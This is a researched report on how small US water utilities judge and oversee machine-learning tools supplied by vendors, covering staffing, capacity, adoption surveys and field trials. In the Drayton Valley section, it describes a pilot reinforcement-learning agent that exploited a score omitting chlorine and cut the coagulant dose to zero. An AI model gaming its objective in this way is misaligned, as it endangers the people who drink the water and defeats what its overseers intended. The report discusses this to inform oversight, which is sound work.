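# How small water utilities oversee machine-learning tools supplied by vendors

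## What is a small water utility, and who runs it?

A small water utility supplies drinking water to a community of 10,000 people or fewer, or collects and treats its wastewater. Most water utilities in the United States are this small, and many depend on a single operator, the person who runs the plant and pipes day to day. Vendors now offer these utilities machine-learning tools, meaning software whose outputs come from a model fitted to data and not only from rules an engineer wrote. These tools recommend or set chemical doses, flag faults, predict the condition of pipes and draft reports. The vendor usually also hosts and maintains the tool. The ability to judge a tool, overrule it or do without it depends first on the people, money and equipment the utility already has.

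### Size classes and counts

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 governs public water systems in the United States. A system counts as public, whoever owns it, if it pipes water to at least 15 connections or regularly serves at least 25 people. A community water system serves residents year-round; the others supply places such as schools, factories and campgrounds that have their own water systems. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards, and nearly all the states enforce them. According to EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2025), the country had 146,585 public water systems in 2021, of which 49,738 were community systems.

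"Small" has no single meaning in official documents. EPA drew the line at 10,000 people in that evaluation and at 3,300 in EPA's *Study on Intractable Public Water Systems Serving Fewer Than 1,000 People* (2022), so two figures for "small systems" may describe different sets of towns. Humphreys (2022), in *Small Water Systems*, a briefing for Congress, sorted the community systems by size and owner:

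| People served | Systems | Share of systems | Private owner | Local government owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 500 | 26,682 | 54% | 18,669 | 6,856 |
| 501 to 3,300 | 13,308 | 27% | 2,913 | 9,367 |
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 4,992 | 10% | 532 | 4,143 |
| More than 10,000 | 4,461 | 9% | 463 | 3,797 |

Seven in ten of the smallest systems are privately owned, typically by a mobile home park or a homeowners' association that supplies water as a sideline. Systems serving more than 500 people usually belong to a local government, where the person who signs a software contract is likely to answer to a town council or an elected board. The remaining systems have federal, state, tribal or mixed owners.

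Customers are distributed quite differently from the systems that serve them. Humphreys put 17 percent of community-system customers, about 54 million people, on systems serving 10,000 or fewer. EPA, using the same database about a year earlier, put the share at 21 percent, or about 66 million. The 26,682 systems in the smallest class serve at most 500 people each, or about 13 million in total. By either estimate, at least 40 million people get their water from systems in the two classes between 501 and 10,000.

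Small systems breach federal standards more often than large ones, partly because of how Congress designed the law. The House committee behind the 1974 Act wanted standards that large metropolitan systems with fairly clean sources could meet. Humphreys observed that this gives most people safe water but leaves smaller systems with rules that fit them less well.

### The operator's week and the people who fill in

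A town of 1,500 might have two wells, a chlorine feed, a storage tank and one paid operator. Every day, including weekends, someone has to check the chlorine level, read the gauges and inspect the pumps. One morning, the operator collects samples from taps around town and sends them to a laboratory. The operator spends the rest of the week refilling the chlorine tank, repairing a leaking main, answering a complaint about brown water and helping the town clerk with the bills. The operator also compiles the test results for the state and, once a year, the water quality report that every community system must provide to its customers.

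The week is invented, but most of the tasks appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*, a federal guide to the occupation. In a large plant, several operators share a shift and specialise, while in a small one a single person may do all the work. *Water and Wastewater Workforce* (2018), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, noted that rural utilities sometimes give their one operator additional duties. The billing in the sketch represents these duties.

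Small water utilities commonly have only one employee. The American Public Works Association's *US water workforce* reports that more than half of all water and wastewater utilities have one or two employees, and about 85 percent have three or fewer. Many have no full-time employee. EPA described most owners and operators of small systems as part-time, and said some have another job that leaves them little chance to learn the system or its rules.

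Small utilities make up for a shortage of staff in several ways. EPA's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) lists volunteers, operators whom neighbouring utilities share to save money, and contract operators who look after several utilities spread over large distances and so spend little time at each. When a town loses its operator, state regulators may help it find someone nearby to work part-time until it can hire. The Department of Agriculture also pays travelling advisers, called circuit riders, to visit rural utilities and give hands-on help. Four of the five small utilities that GAO interviewed had used circuit riders or other help from the department to train their operators.

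These arrangements keep systems legal and running, but they leave many plants unattended for most of the day. Automatic equipment runs unwatched during that time, whether or not it works well. A contract operator who serves five towns will notice a wrong chlorine dose only when an alarm goes off or at the next visit, which makes remote monitoring attractive.

### Age, retirement, vacancies and pay

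People in the industry often say that about 30 percent of the workforce will soon retire, though some say a third and others up to half. In Michigan Public's *Retirements by water and wastewater plant operators are leading to workforce shortages* (2024), an EPA official expected 30 to 50 percent to be eligible within five to ten years. The reporter credited the Brookings Institution but warned that the data were hard to confirm. GAO traced the number, which predates the Brookings work, to a 2010 report for the Water Research Foundation and the American Water Works Association (AWWA), the largest trade body in the field. That report drew on a 2008 AWWA survey, which found that nearly a third of executives and a quarter of operators at the utilities that answered would be eligible to retire by 2013.

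The primary source measured only eligibility to retire, at utilities that chose to reply, over a period that ended more than a decade ago. GAO considered the sample too small and self-selected to generalise from. The 2010 report nonetheless stretched the finding to 30 to 50 percent within ten years. In October 2008, a separate task force had gone further, projecting that 37 percent of water workers and 31 percent of wastewater workers would actually retire within ten years. EPA's *Learn About Workforce Issues* quotes this projection. Industry representatives later told GAO that many workers had put off retirement during the recession, and that people in the trade often stay several years after becoming eligible.

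Later versions mix in a statistic about age. The National League of Cities' *Building a Resilient Water Workforce in U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of the workforce is 55 or older, again citing Brookings. EPA's 2024 workforce report cites one Brookings publication for two different claims, that a third of operators are 55 or older and that a third are eligible to retire within ten years. By June 2026, Water Online's *EPA Report Warns Of Critical 'Labor Shortage And Longterm Staffing Risks'* (2026) reported that up to half of the workforce was "expected to retire by 2035".

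The best current figures on age are less dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*, based on a household survey, shows that about 27,000 of 107,000 operators (25 percent) were 55 or older in 2024. Their median age was 43.5, against 42.2 for all workers. The survey includes few operators, so the margin of error is wide. GAO reported a share of 24.7 percent for 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.6 to 38.7. That range includes a third, but also shares well below the national average. Age also varies by region, and Water Online gives an average of 50 for operators in New England.

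Tempest's *The retiring operator taking the plant with him* cites AWWA's 2025 benchmarking survey, which found that 21 percent of utility employees could retire within five years and 9 percent of positions were vacant. This is the most recent direct measure, but it covers all employees, not just operators, and GAO found that an earlier edition was limited by a small, self-selected sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 10,700 openings for operators each year to 2034, all to replace people who leave, while the number of jobs falls by 7 percent, partly because of automation.

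Few staffing figures are broken down by utility size. In the spring of 2017, the six large utilities in GAO's sample had between 2 and 15 percent of their operator posts vacant, while only one of the five small utilities had any vacancies. That small utility employed 44 operators, so it is very unlike the one in the town of 1,500. The small utilities said they had trouble hiring certified operators, so they trained beginners instead. None of them had done formal workforce planning, compared with five of the six large utilities.

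Median pay for operators was $58,260 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all occupations. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $37,870 and the highest-paid tenth more than $86,160. An Ohio official told EPA's working group that an operator with the state's highest licence earns around $54,000 in the southeast of the state and would probably make $125,000 in a larger city. Cities can therefore hire away the operators that rural utilities train by offering double the wage.

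National percentages are a poor guide to risk for a town with only one operator. If that person leaves, the post is vacant. The town also loses much of what the operator knew about the wells, the awkward valves and the water's seasonal problems, unless a successor has had time to work alongside them.

### How a plant treats water, and what controls it

A plant that draws on a river or lake treats the water in a series of steps called a treatment train. The operator adds a coagulant, usually a salt of aluminium or iron, that makes fine particles stick together. Slow stirring lets the clumps grow, a settling basin lets them sink, and a filter of sand or similar material catches most of what remains. The operator then adds chlorine and holds the water in a tank long enough for the chlorine to inactivate the surviving microbes. The coagulant dose is hard to get right because it depends on the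 weather upstream, and both too little and too much can leave particles in the water.

Treating drinking water is easier for many small systems because they draw it from wells, and clean well water may need little more than chlorine. More than 76 percent of community systems use only groundwater, and wells are especially common among the small ones. A typical wastewater plant settles out solids, blows air through the liquid so that bacteria consume the dissolved waste, settles it again, and often disinfects it before discharge.

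Operators can calculate how much chlorine to add with simple arithmetic. If the 1,500 people in the imagined town each use 100 gallons a day, the wells must supply 0.15 million gallons a day. A dose of 2 milligrams per litre then requires 0.15 × 2 × 8.34, or about 2.5 pounds of chlorine a day, where 8.34 is the weight of a gallon of water in pounds. Operators do sums like this routinely and can use them to quickly check the numbers on a screen.

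Sensors measure flow, tank level, acidity, chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness). Their readings go to a programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that runs pumps, valves and dosing equipment by fixed rules. One rule might start a well pump when the tank falls to ten feet and stop it at eighteen. Another might hold chlorine at a target value, or setpoint, of 0.8 milligrams per litre. If the sensor reads 0.6, the PLC speeds up the feed pump in proportion to the gap. The operator supervises the PLCs through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which displays the readings, raises alarms and lets the operator send commands or change a setpoint, often from home.

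A fitted model produces its numbers in another way. Suppose a plant has three years of daily records of turbidity, water temperature and coagulant dose. The simplest model would be

dose = *a* + *b* × turbidity + *c* × temperature

and the fitting procedure chooses *a*, *b* and *c* so that the squared differences between the formula's doses and the recorded ones add up to as little as possible. Given this morning's readings, the formula then returns a dose. Commercial tools may use far more inputs and thousands of fitted numbers, which nobody can read through as an engineer reads a PLC rule. A model fitted to past doses also reproduces the habits of whoever chose them, including the bad ones. And if the three years contain no flood, its output during a flood is extrapolation. When conditions move away from those in the records, through a new well, say, or an ageing sensor, accuracy falls;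 this is model drift.

In advisory mode, the tool recommends a dose and a person decides whether to use it. In closed-loop mode, the tool adjusts the setpoint or the equipment directly. An operator overrides the tool by rejecting a recommendation or taking back control. The plant then runs on its fallback, which may be the old PLC rules or a person turning valves. An operator's job still includes being able to run the equipment by hand when power or electrical faults stop the plant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

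### From capacity to oversight capacity

The US EPA divides a water utility's capacity to cope into three kinds. Technical capacity means having an adequate water source, sound equipment and staff who know how to operate it. Managerial capacity means having enough people, planning and records to run the organisation. Financial capacity means having enough income from rates and other sources to meet present and future costs. The three depend on one another, since a town that cannot raise its rates cannot pay for a better filter or a second operator.

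EPA applied the scheme to 334 public systems that each served fewer than 1,000 people and had an unresolved health-based violation (a breach of a contaminant limit or a required treatment step) for most of every year from 2016 to 2018. Officials identified at least one technical, managerial or financial barrier at more than 80 percent of them. They assessed only failing systems, so it is unclear how many compliant systems face the same barriers. EPA also acknowledged that managerial and financial capacity are hard to measure.

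None of the three definitions mentions software that an outside company runs. "Oversight capacity" is a working term, with no legal standing, for what a utility needs to judge a tool and act on that judgement. It has five parts: knowledge, time, information, authority and means of control.

Suppose a tool recommends less coagulant on the morning after a storm. The operator needs to know enough chemistry to find this odd, and needs enough time to test several doses in jars of raw water before accepting it. The operator also needs information, including the readings behind the recommendation, the state of the turbidity sensor and the tool's record in earlier storms, some of which may be on the vendor's servers. The town board or the contract must give somebody the authority to refuse the recommendation and, if necessary, end the service. The operator also needs a means of control, such as a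 password, a switch to manual, a PLC program that still works without the tool, or a valve within reach.

Having more of one part does little to make up for lacking another. Thirty years' experience will not help an operator who lacks the password, and the password is of little use to a contract operator who is three towns away and has no time to look. Knowledge fits under technical capacity, and time and authority fit under managerial capacity. Information and means of control depend heavily on what the vendor built and what the contract grants. A utility could therefore satisfy a state reviewer on all three established kinds of capacity and still be unable to see why its dose changed or to change it back.

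## Which machine-learning tools do small utilities buy, and how common are they?

Vendors offer small utilities five main kinds of machine-learning tools. The tools differ most in how directly their output affects the water. A dosing controller acts within seconds, while a forecast of pipe breaks informs the next year's budget. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many small utilities own any of these tools.

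| Tool | Data it needs | Who acts on the output | What a wrong output costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop dosing or pumping | Continuous sensor readings, past settings | The equipment, at once | Badly treated water or an empty tank before anyone looks |
| Advisory dosing | Raw-water readings, past doses and their results | The operator, who sets the dose | Badly treated water if the operator accepts it; wasted chemicals |
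| Fault and leak alarms | Pressure, flow, pump or meter readings | The operator or a repair crew | A wasted trip, or a leak that runs on |
| Predictions of pipe breaks or lead pipes | Pipe age, material and repairs; building records | The manager or the board | Money spent on sound pipe, or a lead pipe left in use |
| Language-model assistants | Manuals, regulations, logs, interviews | Whoever asked the question | Bad advice, or a false figure in a report |

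### Tools that set or recommend a dose

A PLC that holds chlorine at a setpoint corrects the level after the sensor reading drifts. A machine-learning tool in closed-loop mode can use flow, temperature and past records to predict how much chlorine the water will use up, and change the setpoint before the reading moves. Pumping tools similarly predict demand and fill the tank before morning demand rises or while electricity is cheap.

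These tools need sensors that are always accurate. If dirt on a chlorine probe makes it read low, the tool adds chlorine to water that already has enough. The imagined town of 1,500 uses 150,000 gallons a day, so its plant could send out 100,000 gallons at the wrong dose in the 16 hours between visits. An ordinary PLC using the same probe would make the same error. Better predictions also won't fix a plant that mixes its chemicals badly. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency warns in *Drinking Water Advice Note 15* that automatic dosing of any sort can improve compliance but works poorly where the treatment process has design flaws.

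The industry also has plans for "agentic" AI, software that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human input. The International Water Association (2025) expects it to make operating decisions on its own, which would put it at the top of the table. The examples so far come from large organisations. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, an article by the equipment vendor Xylem, features the Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which runs 14 wastewater plants and has worked with other utilities on an agentic system.

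Advisory dosing is an older idea. *Chemical Dosing of Small Water Utilities Using Regression Analysis* appeared in 1991, and the simple dose formula in the previous section also comes from regression. These tools usually recommend a dose of coagulant, which the operator otherwise sets by testing jars of raw water. Too high a dose treats the water badly, wastes money and leaves more sludge to dispose of.

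The best-documented commercial product in the United States is Decision Blue, a cloud-based platform from the Ohio company Fontus Blue that tracks source water quality and recommends treatment doses. According to Imagine H2O's company profile, *Fontus Blue*, the platform includes coaching from human experts and "virtual jar" tests, which estimate the effect of a dose before anyone tries it. The University of Akron reported in *Water treatment software company born at UA is acquired by Baltimore-based company* (2025) that the company's products support hundreds of treatment plants in 15 states. That figure suggests a real market, but it comes from an announcement celebrating the company's sale, published by a university where the founder taught, and it is not broken down by plant size.

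The buyer in June 2025 was USALCO, a leading supplier of aluminium-based treatment chemicals. A utility may therefore get its dosing advice from a company that sells coagulant. No published evidence suggests that the software recommends too much, but operators have reason to run a jar test if doses creep upward.

It is also hard to tell how much of Decision Blue is machine learning. The university described "advanced algorithms", and USALCO called the platform "AI-driven". Either phrase could mean a model fitted to a plant's records, a set of chemical equations, or a mixture of the two. This matters to the operator because chemical equations may still hold in a flood that the records don't cover.

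Universities also offer such tools. The University of South Australia's *WTC-Coag coagulant dose prediction application* is a web application that runs on any mobile device and helps operators choose a coagulant dose. The university recommends using it alongside the usual tests and describes the combination as cheap. One advantage of this kind of software for a small plant is that it can work from readings the operator types in, without a connection to the pumps.

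### Tools that send someone to look

Fault and leak alarms compare current readings with the pattern a model predicts. A sudden drop in pressure may mean a burst main, and a pump that draws more power than usual for the same flow may have a worn bearing. The operator then goes to check. A missed leak wastes treated water, but false alarms may do more harm in a town with one operator. If a tool monitors 600 customer meters and flags one healthy meter in 200 each day, the operator will make three needless trips a day and will soon stop responding to the alarms.

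Pipe-break models predict failures over a period of years. They rank pipes by age, material, soil and past repairs, and the manager uses the ranking to decide which to replace first. A small town with three breaks a year has only 30 per decade, too few to fit much of a model, so the vendor will probably use records from other towns with different soils. A wrong ranking wastes part of the replacement budget, though a crew can often inspect a pipe before the town commits the money.

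Many towns do not know what the pipes between the water main and each house are made of. A model can estimate the chance that a pipe is lead from the house's age, its neighbourhood and what crews found when they dug nearby. If the model wrongly predicts lead, the utility pays for a needless excavation. If it wrongly predicts copper and nobody digs, a family may drink water from a lead pipe for years without anyone knowing.

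### Language-model assistants

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, answer questions, summarise manuals and draft reports. They need no sensors or SCADA connection, so they are the easiest of these tools for a small utility to start using. The Water Research Foundation, which funds studies for the industry, budgeted $68,500 for a project in which utilities try existing models on everyday tasks.

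Two of the pilots took place in small communities. In Carlton, Georgia, the project produced a chatbot called "What Would Jerry Do?", which advises field workers on chlorine. According to Water Online (2025), the developers used hours of interviews with Jerry Kemp, an 82-year-old operator whom utilities across rural Georgia had long consulted, and added regulations and other material. In Victoria, Virginia, a small utility is using AI to turn handwritten water-quality logs into spreadsheets for compliance reporting. The accounts of both pilots come from Qatium's *How GenAI is Supercharging Digital Transformation for Rural Water Utilities* (2025). Qatium, which sells software to utilities and takes part in the project, gave no error rates for either pilot.

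Both pilots show that an assistant's place at the bottom of the table depends on how people use it. If a field worker asks the chatbot how much chlorine to add and then adds that amount, the chatbot becomes an advisory dosing tool, perhaps one without access to the plant's readings. In Victoria, if the software misreads a handwritten 0.2 as 0.8, the spreadsheet will show a healthy chlorine level on a day when there was hardly any, and the state may receive an unintentionally false report.

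### What the surveys counted

The most careful published survey covers only large utilities and is already out of date. For *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, Rapp, Capener and Sowby (2023) used EPA's database to identify the 493 active community water systems in the United States that serve 100,000 people or more. They looked up email addresses for operations directors, or the nearest equivalent, and invited 366 utilities to answer about 15 questions. They received 49 valid replies, a response rate of 13 percent.

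Twelve of the 49 utilities (24 percent) had used AI at some time. They had tested predictions, run models by hand for analysis, or connected AI to part of their operations, but none had a full-scale installation in continuous use. Five had applied AI only in the pipe network, two only in treatment and two in both. Some did not get the benefits they had hoped for. One utility that wanted to save money, time and labour reported other benefits instead. Respondents most often named staff expertise and cost as obstacles.

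The usual formula gives the 24 percent a margin of error of about 11 points either way, but this covers only chance. Missing replies could cause a much larger error. The share among all invited utilities would be 3 percent if none of the 317 that did not reply had used AI, and 90 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. Rapp and colleagues suspected that people who knew little about AI were less likely to answer, and one contact wrote back, "I don't know how to answer this survey."

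The survey was completed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it does not measure the use of such language models. The paper only speculates that utilities may use them for customer service, staff training and report writing. The survey also targeted large utilities because they were the most likely to have tried AI and the easiest to reach. If utilities with engineering departments had no fully integrated AI in 2022, a vendor who claims long experience with it in small plants should be able to name those plants.

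Newer surveys are larger but cover other topics. AWWA's 2026 State of the Water Industry survey included questions on AI use for the first time. *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (AWWA, 2026) reports that 56 percent expected generative AI, which produces text and images, to have some positive impact, and 49 percent had no policy governing its use. The first figure measures only expectations. The lack of policies is more telling, because staff can start using a language model without a purchase order, before anyone has decided whether they should.

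The survey behind AWWA's State of the Water Industry report was voluntary and anonymous, and drew 2,171 respondents between 21 September and 31 October 2025 (Water Finance & Management, *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*). Respondents were individuals, so several could work for the same utility. About two-thirds worked at water utilities. Most of those worked at systems with at least 10,001 connections, according to AWWA's *Water utility leaders contend with forecasting for 'a moving target'* (2026). At two or three people per connection, such a system serves at least 20,000 to 30,000 people, well above the usual cutoff for a small utility.

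Figures like these can change when others repeat them. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reported that nearly half of water utilities had no established priorities for governing AI, but the survey counted people rather than utilities, and AWWA referred to a policy rather than priorities. The article also gave a separate cybersecurity figure for small systems, but AWWA's announcements give no separate AI figure for them.

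Two other surveys from 2026 suggest that few utilities of any size use AI extensively. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) reported that 2 percent of utilities were using AI "at scale", or about two of its 100 respondents. Even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share from well under 1 percent to about 7 percent, and WaterWorld's announcement did not explain how the respondents were chosen or how large their utilities were. Respondents named skills gaps, security worries and lack of support from leaders as the main barriers.

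Black & Veatch, an engineering firm that works for utilities, surveyed more than 600 "water industry leaders and stakeholders" for its 2026 water report. Their average rating for expertise in data science and AI was 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 5. Seventy percent said they collected enough data, but only 19 percent said they used it effectively. The firm did not break these results down by utility size. It also has an interest in finding that utilities need help with data.

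Direct research on small utilities is harder to find. Thao Pham, a consultant at the Government Finance Officers Association, wrote an overview of AI for small systems that points them to aiWATERS, a Virginia Tech framework that sets out what a utility needs to adopt AI successfully, including usable data, governance and transparency. Pham also cites Virginia Tech's finding that utilities often lack their own AI expertise and so depend on vendors, which can limit transparency and trust. The finding helps explain why a small utility would buy a tool rather than build one, but it does not show how many have bought one.

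### Why nobody has a rate for small utilities

EPA's database lists every community water system in the country, so a researcher could draw a random sample of the roughly 45,000 that serve 10,000 people or fewer. Contacting those systems would be harder. Rapp and colleagues had to search for addresses one at a time, and managed to invite only three-quarters of their list of big-city utilities. Many small systems belong to mobile home parks and have no operations director to write to.

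If the true rate is around 5 percent, measuring it to within 2 percentage points would take about 450 replies, or some 3,500 invitations at the response rate Rapp and colleagues achieved. Small utilities would probably reply less often. Hill (2026), testifying to Congress for the National Rural Water Association, described Russellville, Alabama, where 26 employees run a drinking water plant and a wastewater plant without an engineer, lawyer or dedicated compliance officer. A utility with one part-time operator has even less time for questionnaires. The small utilities that do answer may be the ones already interested in technology.

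Surveys that leave out small utilities can also make the whole sector look better equipped than it is. Rapp and colleagues repeat a 2020 article's figure that 93 percent of North American water utilities have SCADA. If that held for all community systems in the United States, 91 percent of which are small, at least 92 percent of the small ones would have it. That is hard to reconcile with Pham's claim that many small utilities lack the sensors, SCADA systems or digital meters that AI requires. Pham's evidence is also weak, since that passage cites a vendor's blog post, but anyone who has to supply a tool with data should check whether the utility has this equipment.

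Survey respondents may not know whether their utility uses machine learning. A vendor can build a machine-learning model into a pump controller, water meter or billing package, or add one in a software update, without changing what the operator sees on the screen. Rapp and colleagues thought that some of their respondents had reported no AI when their equipment already contained it. Respondents can also overreport AI when a vendor gives that label to a set of fixed rules. For a survey to be useful, researchers would have to ask utilities for the make and model of their equipment, then ask the vendors what it contains.

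The wording of a survey question can change the result severalfold. In the survey of large utilities, 24 percent had used AI, and another 25 of the 49 planned to use it within five years or said they might. Together, the two groups make up the 76 percent "using or considering AI". AI Business OS's *AI Adoption in Water Treatment* (2026) similarly combines users and planners, reporting that 68 percent of treatment facilities are implementing AI or plan to within 18 months. It cites "recent industry surveys" without naming any. A board that sees this figure in a sales presentation should disregard it, because there is no way to learn who answered or what they were asked.

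The researchers closest to the question have only been able to guess how common machine-learning tools are at small utilities. Rapp and colleagues expected much lower uptake there because small systems are simpler and leave less to optimise. That reasoning is good for dosing and pumping tools at a plant with two wells and a chlorine feed, but poor for language models used for paperwork, which does not shrink in proportion to the number of customers.

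In March 2026 the Water Research Foundation acknowledged that little was known about whether a pilot at one utility would work at another. The Foundation's *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (2026) offered up to $200,000 for a team to repeat four successful generative AI applications, each at two or more additional utilities of different sizes. The Foundation judged that a full study of the same kind was not yet feasible for agentic AI. Proposals were due in May 2026 and the work should take 15 months, so results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

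## What happened when such tools were tried in small plants?

Researchers and vendors have published few trials in small plants. A machine-learning tool changed a chemical dose by itself in only one of them, in Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000. In California, a university team used models to help run well-water treatment remotely in three small communities. In Brazil, another team compared a model's doses with those a small plant had already used. Some of the reported savings are plausible, but nobody describes deliberately making a tool or its sensors fail as a test.

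### Drayton Valley's miniature plant

Drayton Valley takes its water from the North Saskatchewan River, which is clear under the winter ice and brown with meltwater in spring. The plant adds coagulant, then pumps the water through membranes whose pores hold back particles and microbes. It cleans the membranes by backwashing, which means reversing the flow for a few minutes. According to Alberta Innovates' *AI makes a splash in water treatment optimization* (2024), a wrong coagulant dose can clog the membranes, which are expensive to clean and replace. Alberta Innovates, a provincial agency, paid for the trial.

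The project began in 2020 as a partnership between the town, an engineering start-up called ISL Adapt, and two research groups, one of which was the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) (University of Alberta, *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient*, 2020). The partners built a small treatment plant inside the real one and sent its water to the sewer, so the experiments could not affect the town's supply (Amii, *ISL Adapt*, 2021).

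The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards actions that score well. Everything depends on the score. Liu (2022), in *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from the project, gave the first one as

score = −dose − 114.3 × (turbidity − 0.3)

where the second term applies only if the turbidity of the filtered water reaches 0.3 units. In the winter of 2021 the river was so clean that it never did. Only the first term was left, and in all five runs the agent cut the coagulant to zero.

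By that score, the best coagulant dose was zero. Liu then learned from engineers and operators that the score left out free chlorine, which regulators strictly control. Coagulant removes organic matter that would otherwise react with chlorine and leave less of it to disinfect the water.

The first version also sent its commands to the wrong setpoint, changing the maximum permitted dose instead of the dose itself. Because the pump's control formula divided by that maximum, a higher number meant less coagulant, and a low enough number ran the pump at full speed. The software also replaced missing sensor readings with zeros and could not distinguish them from real zeros, so a dead turbidity meter could have looked like perfectly clear water.

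Liu corrected the score and the setpoint, but the agent at first failed at the harder version of the task. It made a decision every three seconds and showed no improvement after ten hours. A change in dose took about 30 minutes to begin affecting the organic carbon in the filtered water, so the agent had made 600 more decisions before the first one had any visible effect. When the agent made a decision every three minutes instead, the score rose, but this was a single run, and Liu warned that luck or cleaner river water might explain the rise.

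Pilot plants are meant to expose such faults, and none of these affected tap water. But someone still has to write the score in the commercial version. According to RL Core's *Deployment & Integration*, operators provide the limits and the "reward specification", which is another name for the score. The machine-learning researchers left chlorine out of their score even though they had engineers to consult. A town with one operator would probably have to rely on the vendor to write the score and to notice what was missing.

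In later research from the project, *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used readings taken once a second from 480 sensors to forecast what the sensors would show next. Dirt on the sensors, the spring thaw and routine cleaning all changed the patterns in the data. A model that kept learning while in use predicted better than one trained once and then frozen. That is a good reason to use continuous learning, but it also means that a model tested before purchase may behave differently a few months later.

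Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, used more than two years of the pilot's logs to study how to choose an agent's settings, such as how fast it learns, before it goes live. Their agent, too, made predictions without controlling the plant. Their method detected that conditions change over a year but struggled to reproduce the changes of a particular month. The developers' detailed research therefore covers early experiments on control and later work on forecasting. The evidence for closed-loop dosing of the town's own water comes mainly from the company that sells the software.

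### RLCore's results at the main plant

Martha White and Adam White, two of the project's researchers, co-founded RLCore (also written RL Core) in October 2024. By June 2025, its software was adjusting chemical doses and how often filters were washed at the town's plant. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reported that the software ran on servers at the site and that operators set the range within which it could adjust these settings.

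RL Core's main claim in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* is that chemical costs fell by 13 percent compared with the operators' own dosing in 2025. The company also says the plant now responds to a change in one hour instead of twelve, which it calls a 95 percent improvement (the reduction is actually 92 percent). The text gives no dates for the comparison and no turbidity results. The river varies so much that a few weeks of cleaner water could produce a similar saving, a problem Liu had raised three years earlier.

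Some of the saving may also come from cutting a safety margin. Liu explained that operators add more coagulant than their jar tests indicate, in case the river changes suddenly, and that an agent able to react quickly could save the excess. This is sensible while the agent works, but if it stops on a stormy night, the plant may be left at a dose with little in reserve.

Alberta Municipalities, an association of the province's towns and cities, repeats the 13 percent figure in *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* and adds a 15 percent cut in the water wasted by backwashing. It says the results indicate that these gains "are possible", which is a weaker claim than RL Core's. It is unclear which utility the second figure comes from, because RL Core's home page lists a 14.6 percent reduction in backwashing under EPCOR, a much larger utility based in Edmonton. The two numbers may be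 the same result credited to different places.

A second agent controls the backwashing itself. The plant's membranes are arranged in parallel groups, or trains, so one can run with the agent while another serves as the baseline. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports that the permeability of the agent's membranes, meaning how easily water passes through them, went from 11 units below the baseline to 32 above it in ten months. Two trains in one plant should receive much the same water, which removes the largest doubt about the dosing result. However, the baseline train was running an agent made by ISL until September, so for much of the period the company was comparing its agent with ISL's and not with the operators. The company adds that healthier membranes may last longer, which can't be confirmed until they wear out, and that one extra year would save the town $300,000.

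RLCore launched a commercial product, RLTune, at the water industry's main American conference in June 2026, and claimed in its announcement that live installations had cut chemical and energy use by 15 to 25 percent. The 13 percent reduction at Drayton Valley, the only small town it named, falls below that range. One of the company's engineers had cited gains of 10 to 20 percent in some projects, according to Amii's *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025). A small utility has more reason to plan on the Drayton Valley figure than on the advertised range, though that town's plant has far more sensors than most.

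The operators' role is described only in outline. Before an agent goes live, they agree with the company on hard limits for chemical concentrations, pump speeds and the like, and they can take back manual control at any time. Shelley Terry, the town's general manager of infrastructure, said in the launch announcement that chemical use was down and that there were "fewer surprises in the control room". Terry's staff work with the system, so the statement has some value as evidence, but it is a customer's endorsement in a press release. In the WaterWorld interview *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, Martha White compared the agent to an intern who makes the small adjustments that operators have no time for. White also said that the agent does not learn directly from what operators do when they take over. Neither the announcement nor the interview gives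 the number of times operators have taken over, or their reasons.

### Desalinated well water in California

The California project was much smaller and dealt with a different problem, excess salt and nitrate in Salinas Valley wells. A team based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles installed treatment units at the wellheads of three disadvantaged communities. The units use reverse osmosis, which forces water through a membrane that holds back most dissolved substances. The National Alliance for Water Innovation (NAWI) supported the work with federal money and published a summary of the results. Before treatment, the water had between 12 and 80 milligrams of nitrate per litre, measured as nitrogen; the federal limit is 10.

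The three units delivered more than 6 million gallons of safe drinking water. If they did so over the three years for which the team collected data, each supplied about 1,800 gallons a day. At that rate, all three together would supply less than 4 percent of the water used by the imagined town of 1,500. They were still a large improvement for the households they served, because the alternative, bottled water, costs more than a hundred times as much per gallon.

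The team put the cost of the treated water at $2.00 to $2.90 per cubic metre, or $39 to $70 a month for each home, which is similar to the price of metered water nearby. The team also gives this range as the operating cost alone, so it apparently leaves out the $119,000 to $133,000 that each system cost to build. Spread over 20 years at 1,800 gallons a day, and ignoring interest, construction would add about $2.50 per cubic metre, roughly doubling the price. A grant can cover construction in a trial, but a community buying its own system would have to find the money.

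Machine-learning models forecast how each unit would perform over the next 50 to 100 days and estimated readings for sensors that had failed, including the nitrate sensor. The team also used a model fitted at one site as the starting point for the next, a technique called transfer learning, so that a new unit needed less data of its own. With this technique, a new system could deliver drinking water after one or two months of testing instead of six.

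The shorter start-up is the most useful result for other small communities and the one most clearly connected with the models. But the engineers and regulators had also gained experience by the later installations, and the summary does not separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the models. The 6 million gallons are weaker evidence that the models helped, because reverse osmosis removes nitrate with or without a model, and the team reports no unit that ran without machine learning for comparison.

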